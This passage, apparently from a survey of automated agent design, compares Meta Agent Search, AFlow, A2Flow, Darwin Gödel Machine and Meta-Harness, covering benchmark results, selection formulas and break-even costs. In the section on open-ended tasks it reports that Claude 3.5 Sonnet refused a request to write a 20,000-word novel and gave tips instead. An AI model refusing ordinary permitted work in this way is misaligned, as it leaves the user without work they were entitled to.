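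These results are from 2024, and GPT-3.5 was already a weak model then. Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-for-Strong*, reran Meta Agent Search for 30 rounds with GPT-4o-mini as the executor, and most of the advantage disappeared. Self-consistency with five samples beat the searched agent by 84.2 to 82.0 on DROP and by 58.1 to 51.4 on a set of hard MATH problems. On five of the seven benchmarks, at least one hand-made design beat the searched agent, though sometimes by a fraction of a point. The searched agent's clearest success was on GSM-Hard, which consists of school maths problems with awkward numbers, where it beat debate by 52.5 to 49.5. Nie and colleagues ran these tests as a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to tune Meta Agent Search for the new executor.

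### Do the agents work elsewhere?

Hu and colleagues ran the three best agents from the MGSM search on other benchmarks, unchanged and still with GPT-3.5. For each benchmark, the table compares the best of the three with the best hand-made design.

| Benchmark | Best hand-made design | Best agent from the MGSM search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 43.6 | 69.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0 | 31.2 |
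| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| ASDiv (simple word problems) | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| DROP | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 29.9 |

The 26-point gain on GSM8K is the largest, but GSM8K is also the benchmark most similar to MGSM, which consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages. The six-point gain on DROP is more surprising, because DROP tests reading comprehension and the search had selected these agents for maths. An agent from a search on DROP itself scored higher, at 79.4. On MMLU and GPQA the differences are within the margins of error.

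They also ran three agents from the ARC search with three other models as executors. "Self-refinement" in the table is the hand-made design that scored highest with each of those models.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-refinement | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
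| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

With GPT-4o, all three agents beat self-refinement. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one beat it by nine points and the other two roughly matched it. The agent with the elaborate feedback, which had scored highest with GPT-3.5, came last of the three with every other model. Hu and colleagues think that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging and revising its own answers and so needed more elaborate feedback, while stronger models did better with simple feedback and more rounds of revision. However, the three agents were only a point apart with GPT-3.5, well within the margin of error, so those scores don't establish a ranking. The agents were also chosen using scores on these same test puzzles, which probably inflates the GPT-3.5 scores most.

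### Does the meta-agent learn from the archive?

The main challenge to Meta Agent Search came from El and colleagues, who published it in the findings of a leading language-processing conference, EMNLP, in 2025. They kept the loop, the models and the four benchmarks, and changed only which designs the meta-agent saw:

- In the *cumulative* version it saw every earlier design, as in the original method.
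- In the *parallel* version it saw only the seven hand-made designs, however many rounds had passed. Each new agent was therefore an independent attempt.
- In the *evolutionary* version it saw the seven best designs so far.

Each version ran three times per benchmark, and each search lasted 30 rounds. The agent with the best score on the search set then answered new questions, 160 for GPQA and 200 for each of the other benchmarks. The table shows the average test scores, with the spread over the three runs in brackets.

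| | Best hand-made | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 64.8 (1.3) | 71.9 (3.2) | 72.6 (7.8) | 73.2 (5.1) |
| MGSM | 38.4 (2.8) | 41.2 (4.8) | 51.8 (7.6) | 53.5 (2.0) |
| MMLU | 62.8 (2.3) | 66.2 (4.2) | 67.8 (0.8) | 65.8 (3.3) |
| GPQA | 30.0 (2.4) | 29.7 (2.7) | 31.3 (0.0) | 28.5 (3.1) |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

All three versions of the search beat the hand-made designs on average, so searching helped. But the version that ignored earlier designs did better than the cumulative version, which read all of them. If the meta-agent were learning from a growing archive, the cumulative version should have done much better than thirty independent attempts. Nie and colleagues similarly report that searches of this kind sometimes do no better than random sampling of workflows.

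About three quarters of the parallel version's lead comes from MGSM, and the differences on the other benchmarks are small compared with the spread. Even on MGSM there were only three runs, so chance could have affected the results considerably. If the spreads are standard deviations, the parallel version leads on MGSM by about two standard errors and the evolutionary version by about four. The evidence that showing seven good designs is more useful than showing the full list is therefore fairly strong for maths and weak elsewhere.

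El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary version improves on the parallel one. This is true of typical designs on the search set, where the evolutionary version's fifteen best agents averaged 53.1, compared with 51.2 for the parallel version and 44.0 for the cumulative one. But someone would deploy only the top agent from a search, and on new questions the parallel version's top agent beat the evolutionary version's by less than a point on average.

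The cumulative version is also a replication of Meta Agent Search, and it scored lower than the original on all four benchmarks. It averaged 71.9 on DROP and 41.2 on MGSM over three searches, while Hu and colleagues reported 79.4 and 53.4. The two teams tested on different samples of questions, which may explain some of the gap.

It is unclear why a longer list would hurt. The average score of the fifteen best agents had a spread of 17 points across the cumulative searches on MGSM, which suggests that at least one search produced many agents that barely worked. GPT-4o may have written worse code after reading a long prompt, or imitated the bad designs along with the good ones. A newer meta-agent might perform better with a long list.

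### Thirty designs, one in use

A search writes thirty agents and normally keeps one. If the others solved different questions, a program that sent each question to the right agent could do much better than any single agent. El and colleagues checked for this by recording each agent's scores on all the search questions as a vector $s_i$ and comparing the vectors by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{s_i \cdot s_j}{\lVert s_i\rVert\,\lVert s_j\rVert}$$

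Suppose two agents each solve 60 of 100 questions. If 48 of those questions are the same, their similarity is 48/60, or 0.8. If their successes were independent, they would share about 36, for a similarity of 0.6.

El and colleagues found that the agents tended to succeed on the same questions. The evolutionary searches produced the most similar agents, which makes sense because each new agent had the same few successful parents. The cumulative searches produced the least similar ones. But the measure gives accurate agents higher similarity scores. Two independent agents that each solve 30 of 100 questions have a similarity of only 0.3, so the cumulative agents may look diverse partly because they were less accurate. The researchers acknowledge this bias, and they saw similar trends when they repeated the analysis with a measure that also counts shared failures.

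They also measured *coverage*, the share of questions that at least one agent got right, over all 90 agents from three runs. It averaged 94.2% for the cumulative version, 95.9% for the parallel version and 94.4% for the evolutionary version, while the best single agents scored about 60% on the same questions. High coverage means little on multiple-choice questions, because at least one of 90 independent random guessers would get practically every four-option question right. The agents still missed 6 to 8% on GPQA, which suggests that their errors overlapped heavily.

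MGSM is more informative because its answers are numbers, which are hard to guess. The parallel agents covered 95.3% of its questions, compared with 56.2% for the best single agent. Running any one agent ninety times would produce some of this gain, but the study doesn't report how much. Turning coverage into accuracy would require a way to recognise the right answer among the ninety.

### When does a search pay for itself?

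A search has a fixed design cost $C_0$, which covers writing the candidates and scoring them. After that, each question costs $C_d$ to answer with the designed agent. Answering $n$ questions therefore costs

$$C_0 + n\,C_d$$

A hand-made agent has no design cost and costs $C_h$ per question. El and colleagues asked how many questions it takes before the designed agent has the lower cost per *correct* answer. If the two agents have accuracies $p_d$ and $p_h$, the costs per correct answer are equal when

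$$n^* = \frac{C_0}{C_h\,\dfrac{p_d}{p_h} - C_d}$$

The denominator is positive only if accuracy rises by a larger proportion than the cost per question. Otherwise, the search never pays for itself. Suppose a search costs $10 and raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, an increase of about 17%. If the cost per question rises from 1 cent to 1.1 cents, the search breaks even after 15,000 questions. If it rises to 1.2 cents, a 20% increase, the search never breaks even.

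In the experiments, the parallel version broke even at about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. It never broke even on the other two benchmarks, and the cumulative and evolutionary versions never broke even on any of the four. The search helped most on MGSM, where the parallel version raised accuracy by about a third, but the agents it designed were so much more expensive to run that each correct answer still cost more.

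Showing the full archive was the most expensive and least accurate option. The cost of writing the next agent grew steadily with the length of the archive, and the resulting agents were the most expensive to run on the executor. When the executor is cheap, writing agents can cost more than running them. Nie and colleagues spent about $20 running the method on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini, more than half of it on the meta-agent. Hu and colleagues had paid about $300 per run on each question-answering benchmark, mostly for calls to GPT-3.5. Cheaper models don't necessarily make a search more worthwhile. If all prices fall by the same factor, every term in the formula shrinks by that factor and $n^*$ stays the same.

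As El and colleagues say, cost per correct answer suits tasks where answers are easy to check, because a user can discard the wrong ones and try again. It is a poor guide when correct answers are valuable or mistakes are costly. If each correct answer in the invented example is worth a dollar, ten extra correct answers per hundred questions repay the $10 search after about 100 questions. So "never breaks even" means that a designed agent is an expensive way to get many correct answers, but it can still be worth having.

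### What is left of the stepping stones?

The study by El and colleagues tested one family of methods using two models that are now old, with three runs per condition. Its results are evidence against pasting a whole archive into a prompt, but not against keeping an archive, since the evolutionary version also keeps one and chooses from it.

The best evidence that old designs can serve as stepping stones comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes all three inventors of Meta Agent Search. In this system, coding agents rewrote their own code over 80 rounds. Each round picks a parent from the archive, and a model reads the log of one of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement. An agent is more likely to be picked if it has a higher score and fewer direct children that can still edit code. For example, an agent that solves 30% of its tasks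 and has no such children is slightly more likely to be picked than one that solves 50% and has four. Weak designs therefore keep getting chances that they wouldn't get under a rule that shows only the seven best.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the system with three restricted versions. SWE-bench is a set of real software bugs to fix, and Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

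| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always branch from the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Archive, but the first agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always continue from the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without an archive, the search barely improved on the starting agent, which scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot. This is a fairly weak baseline, because one bad change harms every agent that follows. Always branching from the best agent is a stronger baseline, and the full system beat it by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that always branched from the best agent would not have continued from either.

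These results have weaknesses. The scores come from the tasks that guided the search, and an eight-point difference on Polyglot is only four tasks out of fifty. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3, which suggests the lead is more than luck, but the restricted versions have no such repeats. A full SWE-bench run also cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each.

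More recent studies find that records of past attempts are of limited help unless they are organised. In *SelfSearch* (2026), another system of self-modifying coding agents, removing the records of earlier rounds but keeping the improved code lowered success on SWE-bench by 2.1 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. *ADIAS* (2026) keeps a running list of unsolved problems in the current design and uses it to choose the next change. Replacing that list with a raw archive of candidates, scores and logs made the agents worse. The strongest of the reduced versions, which simply revised the best candidate, still scored 9 to 19 points below the full method on three benchmarks.

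A stronger meta-agent doesn't remove the problem either. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, adapted Meta Agent Search to agents that navigate and answer questions in simulated buildings. They kept its flat archive but ran the search with Claude Opus 4.7, which had access to logs. Success on new episodes rose by 5.1 points for one navigation system and fell by 9.0 for another. No candidate beat the starting design for the question-answering system. Most of the 9-point loss came from adding a vote over three samples, one of the most familiar patterns in the field.

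The search also repeated itself. On average, 60% of its attempts on a system were the same type of change, compared with 43% for an adapted version of AFlow and 38% for the team's own method, which records the types of change it has already tried. On one navigation system, six rounds ended with identical scores. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GPQA, where accuracy often peaked early in the search and then fell or levelled off. The archive holds many earlier designs, but the algorithm has no rule for when to refine one and when to leave it alone.

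## How does AFlow search a tree of workflows?

In each round, AFlow randomly picks one of the best workflows so far, favoring those with higher scores, and the meta-agent makes one change to it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known for its use in programs that play board games.

### Monte Carlo tree search, and what AFlow keeps of it

In a game program, each node of the tree is a position and each branch is a move. Each round of the search has four steps. In *selection*, the program follows branches down from the current position, preferring moves that have done well or that it has seldom tried. In *expansion*, it adds a new position at the edge of the tree. In the *playout*, it plays the game from there to the end with random or very quickly chosen moves. In *backpropagation*, it uses the result to update the average score of every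 position on the path it took. A move that looked bad at first can recover if later playouts through it keep ending in wins.

AFlow's steps have similar names to those of Monte Carlo tree search, but most of them work differently. A node is a complete workflow, and a branch is an edit to its prompts or code. The executor can run a finished workflow on real questions and score it directly, so AFlow needs no playout. AFlow picks the next workflow to edit from a short list of the best ones anywhere in the tree, instead of walking down from the root. A child's score never changes its parent's score, so five failed edits in a row don't change a workflow's chance of being picked, provided the list stays the same.

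AFlow's tree mostly just records which edit produced which workflow. I would call AFlow an evolutionary search that keeps a good history of its attempts. It also runs only 20 rounds, while a game-playing program might run thousands.

### What the search can write

Zhang and colleagues describe each model call by its model, its prompt, its temperature (how random the output is) and its output format. Python code connects the calls. To keep the space manageable, AFlow fixes the model, temperature and format, and searches over the rest:

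$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{AFlow}} = \{(P_1,\dots,P_n,\,E,\,O_1,\dots,O_n)\}$$

The $P_i$ are prompts, $E$ is the connecting code, and the $O_i$ are *operators*, seven ready-made building blocks that the code can call.

| Operator | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Custom | Makes one model call with a prompt that the meta-agent writes |
| Generate | Writes an answer or a piece of code |
| Format | Rewrites a solution in the required form |
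| Review and Revise | Criticises a solution, then rewrites it using the criticism |
| Ensemble | Shows the model several solutions and asks it to pick one |
| Test | Runs code on public test cases and asks for a repair if it fails, up to three times |
| Programmer | Writes a Python program for the question and runs it, with up to three attempts |

Ensemble uses another model call to choose among the answers, whereas self-consistency, as defined earlier, uses code to count votes. Ensemble can therefore handle answers that never match word for word, such as programs.

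The meta-agent gets only some of the seven operators, depending on the type of task. In the released script (didi, 2024), it gets Custom, Ensemble and Programmer for maths; Custom, Ensemble and an answer generator for reading comprehension; and Custom, Ensemble, a code generator and Test for coding. So a person decides before the search begins that maths agents should be able to run Python and that coding agents should be able to test their work.

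The best workflow for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, appeared in round 14. In simplified form it looks like this:

```python
def workflow(problem):
    drafts = [write_code(problem, WRITE_PROMPT) for _ in range(3)]
    best = ensemble(problem, drafts)
    result = test(problem, best)
    if result.passed:
        return result.code
    return custom(problem, best, result, FIX_PROMPT)
```

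It makes four to eight model calls per exercise, depending on how many repairs the code needs. The search supplied the arrangement and the two prompts, and people had written everything else in advance.

### Choosing a workflow to change

The search begins with a blank template, a single model call without any instructions. From then on, each round draws a parent from the $k$ highest-scoring workflows and the blank template. If $n$ workflows are on the list and workflow $i$ has score $s_i$, its chance of being drawn is

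$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{\exp(\alpha(s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\alpha(s_j - s_{\max}))}$$

The first term gives every workflow the same probability. The second favours workflows with high scores, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. AFlow uses $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, so a fifth of the probability is spread evenly and the rest depends on the scores.

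For example, three workflows with scores of 80, 78 and 70 trail the best score by 0, 2 and 10 points, so their exponentials are 1, $e^{-0.8} \approx 0.449$ and $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.681, 0.306 and 0.012. Multiplying by 0.8 and adding the even share of 0.067 gives chances of about 0.61, 0.31 and 0.08. Most of the third workflow's chance comes from the even share.

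The chances depend on the units of the scores. If the same scores are written as 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, the exponentials are all close to 1 and the chances are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.33. The search would then choose almost evenly among the workflows on its list. The published log of a run on MATH stores its scores as fractions, so anyone who implements the formula has to multiply them by 100 first.

The paper is also inconsistent about the settings. Its appendix swaps the two values, with $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, which would give the three workflows chances of 0.47, 0.36 and 0.18 and make the search explore noticeably more.

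Including the blank template lets the search start afresh if it gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues' released code uses a list of four by default, which matches the three best workflows plus the blank one described in the appendix. The even share then gives the template at least a 5% chance of being drawn in each round, or about a 62% chance of being drawn at least once in the 19 rounds after the first. In the MATH run, the search drew the template in round 8, when at least three other workflows had higher scores.

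### Changing it, scoring it and recording the result

The meta-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original experiments, reads the chosen workflow, every edit already tried on it, and whether each edit helped. It also reads logs of questions the workflow got wrong, with the expected answers. This is far more feedback than the single overall score that Meta Agent Search provides. The meta-agent's instructions are to make one modification at a time and keep the workflow's complexity to at most 10.

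The executor then runs the new workflow five times on the search set, and AFlow averages the results. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every executor except DeepSeek-V2.5. At that setting a model gives much the same answer each time, which limits how much the repeated runs help. A bigger problem, which repetition doesn't address, is that a search set of a hundred or so questions may be unrepresentative.

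Finally, AFlow stores the edit with the parent and marks it as a success if the child scored higher. The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the top three workflows have not changed for five rounds.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this procedure can reach any workflow in the space and will find an optimal one in a finite number of rounds, provided the meta-agent always has some chance of writing an improvement. Like the argument from Turing completeness, this gives no reason to expect a good result within 20 rounds, so the evidence for AFlow has to come from the experiments.

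### Two runs, one with its scores

On GSM8K, the run improved on the blank template in small steps. Rounds 2 and 3 each added an operator, and rounds 8 and 10 each changed a prompt. Changes on other branches lowered accuracy. In round 5, the meta-agent added a review step that altered finished answers without any further reasoning. In round 14, it added a step that rephrased the question but focused on information about discounts, presumably because of some questions in the logs. Both failures were kept in the records of their parent workflows, and the search could continue from a better workflow.

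The final GSM8K workflow scored 93.5% on the test set, only 0.8 percentage points more than a direct call to the model. The direct call already scored 92.7%, so there was little room for improvement.

The run on MATH had more room to improve. These are some of the rounds from the log that Zhang and colleagues published, with their scores on the search set.

| Round | Built on | Change | Score (%) |
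| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | Blank template | 48.7 |
| 2 | 1 | Add Programmer and a call that formats the answer | 52.4 |
| 3 | 2 | Add Ensemble | 52.8 |
| 5 | 3 | Add a detailed solution and compare approaches | 55.1 |
| 6 | 2 | Add Ensemble | 47.2 |
| 8 | 1 | Add Ensemble | 43.4 |
| 9 | 3 | Add a detailed solution and compare approaches | 53.8 |
| 12 | 9 | Add several solution approaches | 0.0 |
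| 16 | 9 | Add several solution approaches | 52.1 |

AFlow found its best workflow in round 5, and none of the later edits to it helped. This workflow produces four solutions, one of them based on the output of a Python program, and has the model choose among them. AFlow scored 56.2% on the test set, so the gain over the blank template persisted on new questions.

The memory's short description of an edit evidently leaves out much of what decides whether the edit works. In the log, the meta-agent described its edits in rounds 3 and 6 in the same words, yet one of the resulting workflows scored 52.8 and the other 47.2. Rounds 12 and 16 also share a description, and one of those workflows got every question wrong, most likely because of a bug. The memory can therefore lead the meta-agent to avoid a good idea because of one bad implementation, although in this run the meta-agent kept trying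 the same ideas.

Some of the successes are also tiny. All the scores are consistent with a set of 119 questions run five times, for 595 answers per round. Round 3 counted as an improvement on round 2 because two more of its answers were correct.

Part of the early gain came from formatting. The round 2 prompt required the executor to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the round 8 prompt required only a clear and concise answer. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason round 8 scored below the blank template. The meta-agent had inferred the required format from the logs without seeing the grading rules. This is useful, but a person who knew the rules could have added the same instruction by hand.

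### The results in 2024

The executor in the main comparison was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that many later models outperform. "Direct call" means asking the model once, without special prompting. The HotpotQA and DROP columns show F1 scores, which give partial credit, and the other columns show the percentage of correct answers. All figures are averages of three test runs.

| | HotpotQA | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
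| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct call | 68.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
| Self-consistency, 5 samples | 68.9 | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| Meta Agent Search | 64.5 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 73.5 | 80.6 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |

Self-consistency had the best average score of the six hand-made designs. AFlow beat it by 4.3 points, which Zhang and colleagues report as 5.7% because they divide the gap by the lower score. The 19.5% improvement they report over Meta Agent Search is also relative, and corresponds to a gap of 13.1 points.

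About three quarters of the 4.3 points come from the four coding and maths benchmarks, where AFlow's operators can run code. The hand-made designs are prompting methods that can't. The largest gain, almost ten points, is on MBPP, which has no public test cases, so the Test operator uses the first test case of each problem. Being able to try a program on a real test and repair it gives an agent a big advantage, whether a person or a search designed the agent. A fairer comparison would have been with a hand-written workflow that used the same operators, such as three drafts, a test and a repair.

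AFlow still beat self-consistency by 4.6 points on HotpotQA, where there was no code to run. The winning workflow generates three answers, has the model choose one, and then shortens that answer to a name or short phrase. F1 penalises extra words, so the last step may account for most of the lead. Zhang and colleagues also identify formatting as a factor in these scores.

### Why did Meta Agent Search do so badly?

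In this rerun, Meta Agent Search scored 5.6 points below a direct call to the model. It used the same meta-agent and executor as AFlow and ran for 30 rounds instead of AFlow's 20. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to the flat archive, a growing list of complete workflows labelled only with their order and score. They argue that it gives the meta-agent too much irrelevant information and too little guidance.

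They illustrate this with the agent it found for HotpotQA. Three "experts" answer the question, then the agent runs two rounds of retrieval, verification and refinement before a last call gives the answer, for 14 calls in all. The retrieval step sounds sensible but does nothing useful. The model is supposed to look things up in a knowledge base, but the code doesn't connect it to one, so it can only produce text that reads like a search result.

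Even so, the size of the deficit is suspicious. The original method's archive starts with chain of thought and self-consistency, which scored 48.8 and 50.4 on MATH in this comparison, while the searched agent scored 35.4. If the search kept its best design, its scoring of candidates must have been very inaccurate for it to finish so far below two of its own starting points. A problem with the setup, such as answers in a form that the grader rejected, seems at least as likely. When Nie and colleagues reran the method with the same executor, it scored close to the hand-made designs, as it did in a rerun by Zhou and colleagues.

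The comparison is also a poor test of the tree, because AFlow's different building blocks, its logs of wrong answers or its rule of one edit per round could have produced the gap. Measuring the tree's contribution would require keeping all three and replacing only the selection rule and the record of edits with a flat list. The paper's one ablation, an experiment that removes a component to measure its effect, removes the operators instead.

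### How much do the operators matter?

Without the operators, AFlow's score on GSM8K fell by only 0.4 points, to 93.1%. Zhang and colleagues chose this benchmark because its many questions reduce noise, but scores were already so high without the operators that adding them could make little difference. The same experiment would have been much more informative on MBPP or MATH, where running code seems to matter.

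In the ablation without operators, the search found a workflow that asks for three solutions, one by standard algebra, one with a diagram and one by estimation. A fourth call compares them and picks the best. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that AFlow can invent an ensemble on its own. However, AFlow's standard instructions suggest trying an ensemble, which they describe as generating several answers and then voting or checking for a majority. Unless Zhang and colleagues removed that passage for the ablation, the meta-agent was following that suggestion.

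### Other executors, and the cost of running the workflows

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on HumanEval twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the executor and once with DeepSeek-V2.5. They then tested both resulting workflows on four models.

| Executor | Direct call | Best hand-made design | Workflow found with GPT-4o-mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 90.8 |
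| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

The two models that ran workflows during the search each scored highest with the workflow found using that model. GPT-4o-mini scored 3.9 points lower with the workflow found using DeepSeek, which put it below self-consistency. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different models need different workflows. But the test set has only 131 problems, so the 3.9-point gap is about five problems, and every other difference between the two workflows is one problem. There is stronger evidence that a workflow found with one model usually beat the hand-made designs when run on another. All these results come from one benchmark, and the workflows were tested on the same kind of problem used in the search.

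Running GPT-4o-mini on the whole test set cost 2 cents with direct calls, 18 cents with self-consistency and 5 cents with its AFlow workflow, which was the most accurate of the three. So AFlow's higher accuracy on this benchmark did not come simply from making more model calls than self-consistency. Direct calls to GPT-4o cost 64 cents and scored slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini with its workflow. DeepSeek-V2.5 with the workflow found for GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o's 93.9% at less than a twentieth of the price.

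These figures exclude the cost of the search. A fifth of HumanEval is about 33 problems, so running each of 20 candidates on them five times takes as many executions as 25 passes through the test set. If the average candidate costs as much to run as the final workflow, the search costs roughly $1.30 for the executor, plus the calls to the meta-agent. The final workflow would save enough over GPT-4o to cover that $1.30 after about 300 problems, but it saves nothing over direct calls to GPT-4o-mini.

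### Searching without an answer key

AFlow needs a score, but many tasks have no answer key. Zhang and colleagues ran the search on two open-ended tasks, using GPT-4o to grade the outputs out of 20. Three paid annotators also scored the outputs as a check. One task was to write a 20,000-word novel. When asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused and gave some writing tips. After eight rounds, AFlow found a workflow that writes an outline, then character profiles, then one chapter at a time. It produced about 27,000 words, and the human score rose from 2 to 19.3.

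On the other task, proposing research ideas, GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed on the best and worst rounds, but GPT-4o gave the worst round 17.6 and the annotators gave it 9.7. This matters because the selection formula uses the size of the differences between scores, not just their ranking. If the grader compresses those differences, the search will return to bad workflows too often. Both trials were small, and the novel came from a single assignment, so they show that the method can run with a model as judge but provide little evidence of how reliably it improves the work.

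### Finding the faulty step, and generating the operators

The meta-agent in AFlow is given the failed edits and the wrong answers, but it has to guess which step of the workflow caused them. JudgeFlow (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate judge that uses the records of failed runs to rank the workflow's blocks by how responsible they were. The meta-agent then edits the worst one. *BayesFlow* samples workflows instead of searching for a single best one. The meta-agent supplies a prior, a starting guess about which workflows are plausible, and BayesFlow gives more weight to those with a higher reward $R$, in proportion to $\exp(R)$.

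Both methods still depend on what a workflow is made of, and in AFlow people decide that for each kind of task. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A2Flow*, object that hand-made operators need redesigning for every new setting and that nobody has shown them to be close to optimal. Their system generates operators from example tasks before the search starts, in three stages:

1. A language model turns each example into a small program and splits it into blocks, each with one input and one output and no branching. Every block is a first draft of an operator.
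2. The model groups blocks that do similar jobs and writes a more general version of each group.
3. Six independent attempts each refine this set in three steps of extended reasoning. The model then merges the six results into a final set of general operators, such as "execute" or "verify".

The operators are Python code, and a program checks that they run. If one fails, the model gets the error and tries again. The examples come from the 20% of the data that guides the search, so the test questions stay out of the process.

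The search that follows is AFlow's, with the new operators in place of the old ones and one other change. In AFlow as Zhao and colleagues describe it, each operator receives only the output of the one before. A2Flow keeps all earlier outputs in a memory that every operator can read. If $f_k$ is the $k$-th operator, $P_k$ its prompt and $\mathcal{M}_{k-1}$ the outputs so far, its result is

$$o_k = f_k(\text{input}_k,\, P_k,\, \mathcal{M}_{k-1})$$

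A step that checks an answer can then see the original plan as well as the latest draft.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on eight benchmarks. They report an average improvement over the best earlier methods of 2.4% on general tasks and 19.3% on embodied ones, where an agent acts in a simulated environment, while using 37% fewer resources. The difference makes sense because AFlow's operators came from published work on maths, coding and question answering, so automatic ones could add little there, whereas nobody had prepared operators for household chores in a text game. However, the reported gains come from the new operators and the memory together, and an agent that acts over many steps could benefit a great deal from remembering earlier ones.

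With A2Flow, people no longer write the operators, but they still supply the worked examples and the prompts for all three stages. They also decide that a workflow should consist of blocks that pass text to one another.

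## What changes when the designer is a coding agent that can read every past run?

AFlow and A2Flow search only over workflows. Other searches can change the whole harness, including the executor's tools, its memory and the loop that controls when it stops. The Darwin Gödel Machine let coding agents rewrite their own tools and control logic in 2025, and searches over whole harnesses became common in 2026. Meta-agents used to be mostly language models that read one long prompt and replied with a program. Now they are often coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex, which open files, run commands and edit code over many steps.

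On a long task, what a harness stores or shows can cause a failure many steps later, and finding the cause takes a detailed record. Lee and colleagues estimate that testing one harness can produce a record of up to 10 million tokens, compared with at most 26,000 for six earlier methods of improving prompts and programs. That is far more than a meta-agent can read at once, but a coding agent can search the record and open only the parts it needs. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

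*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of search. In procedure-based search, fixed rules pick an earlier candidate and produce the next one. In agent-based search, a general-purpose agent reads the history and decides what to do. AFlow is procedure-based. Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues published in March 2026, leaves nearly all of these decisions to the agent.

### Meta-Harness

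The archive in Meta-Harness is a directory with one folder per candidate. Each folder holds the candidate's source code, its scores and its *traces*, which are full records of its runs with every prompt, tool call, model output and change to memory. The search starts from a few hand-made harnesses and repeats these steps:

1. The meta-agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, looks through the folders with ordinary commands for searching and reading files.
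2. It writes a few new harnesses, usually two or three per round.
3. After a quick interface check, a separate program runs the harnesses on the search set and saves the results in new folders.

The meta-agent chooses which earlier designs to build on, with no set rule for selecting a parent. It can edit the best harness so far, combine two old ones or start again, but it often starts from a strong earlier design. In one run it read a median of 82 files per round, about 40% code and 40% traces, and referred to more than 20 earlier candidates in each round.

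People still steer the search by writing a short file of instructions on what the meta-agent may change and what it must produce. In Lee and colleagues' experience, improving this file helped more than changing the number of rounds or candidates. They advise against using the file to tell the meta-agent how to diagnose failures.

At the end of a search, Lee and colleagues test the *Pareto frontier*, the candidates that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and the amount of text added to the executor's prompt. A search for text classifiers tried 40 candidates in 20 rounds and left eight on the frontier. The one that added the least text, about 5,400 characters, scored 40.1% on the test set, while the most accurate added 45,500 characters and scored 48.6%. A user can then choose between higher accuracy and a shorter prompt. Another search, on maths problems, tried 109 candidates in 40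 rounds.

### Are traces more useful than scores?

To find out which information matters, Lee and colleagues repeated the text classification search with parts of the record removed. The first row below comes from a separate baseline in which the meta-agent made independent attempts from the starting design. All figures are percent accuracy on the search set.

| What the meta-agent could read about earlier candidates | Median candidate | Best candidate |
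| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

With the traces, the median candidate beat the best candidate from every other version. Without them, the history did not help, since the best independent attempt beat the best candidate from both reduced versions. Code and scores are roughly what Meta Agent Search provides, and El and colleagues had also found that Meta Agent Search did no better than independent attempts. This is probably because the meta-agent can see from a score that a design failed, but not what to fix.

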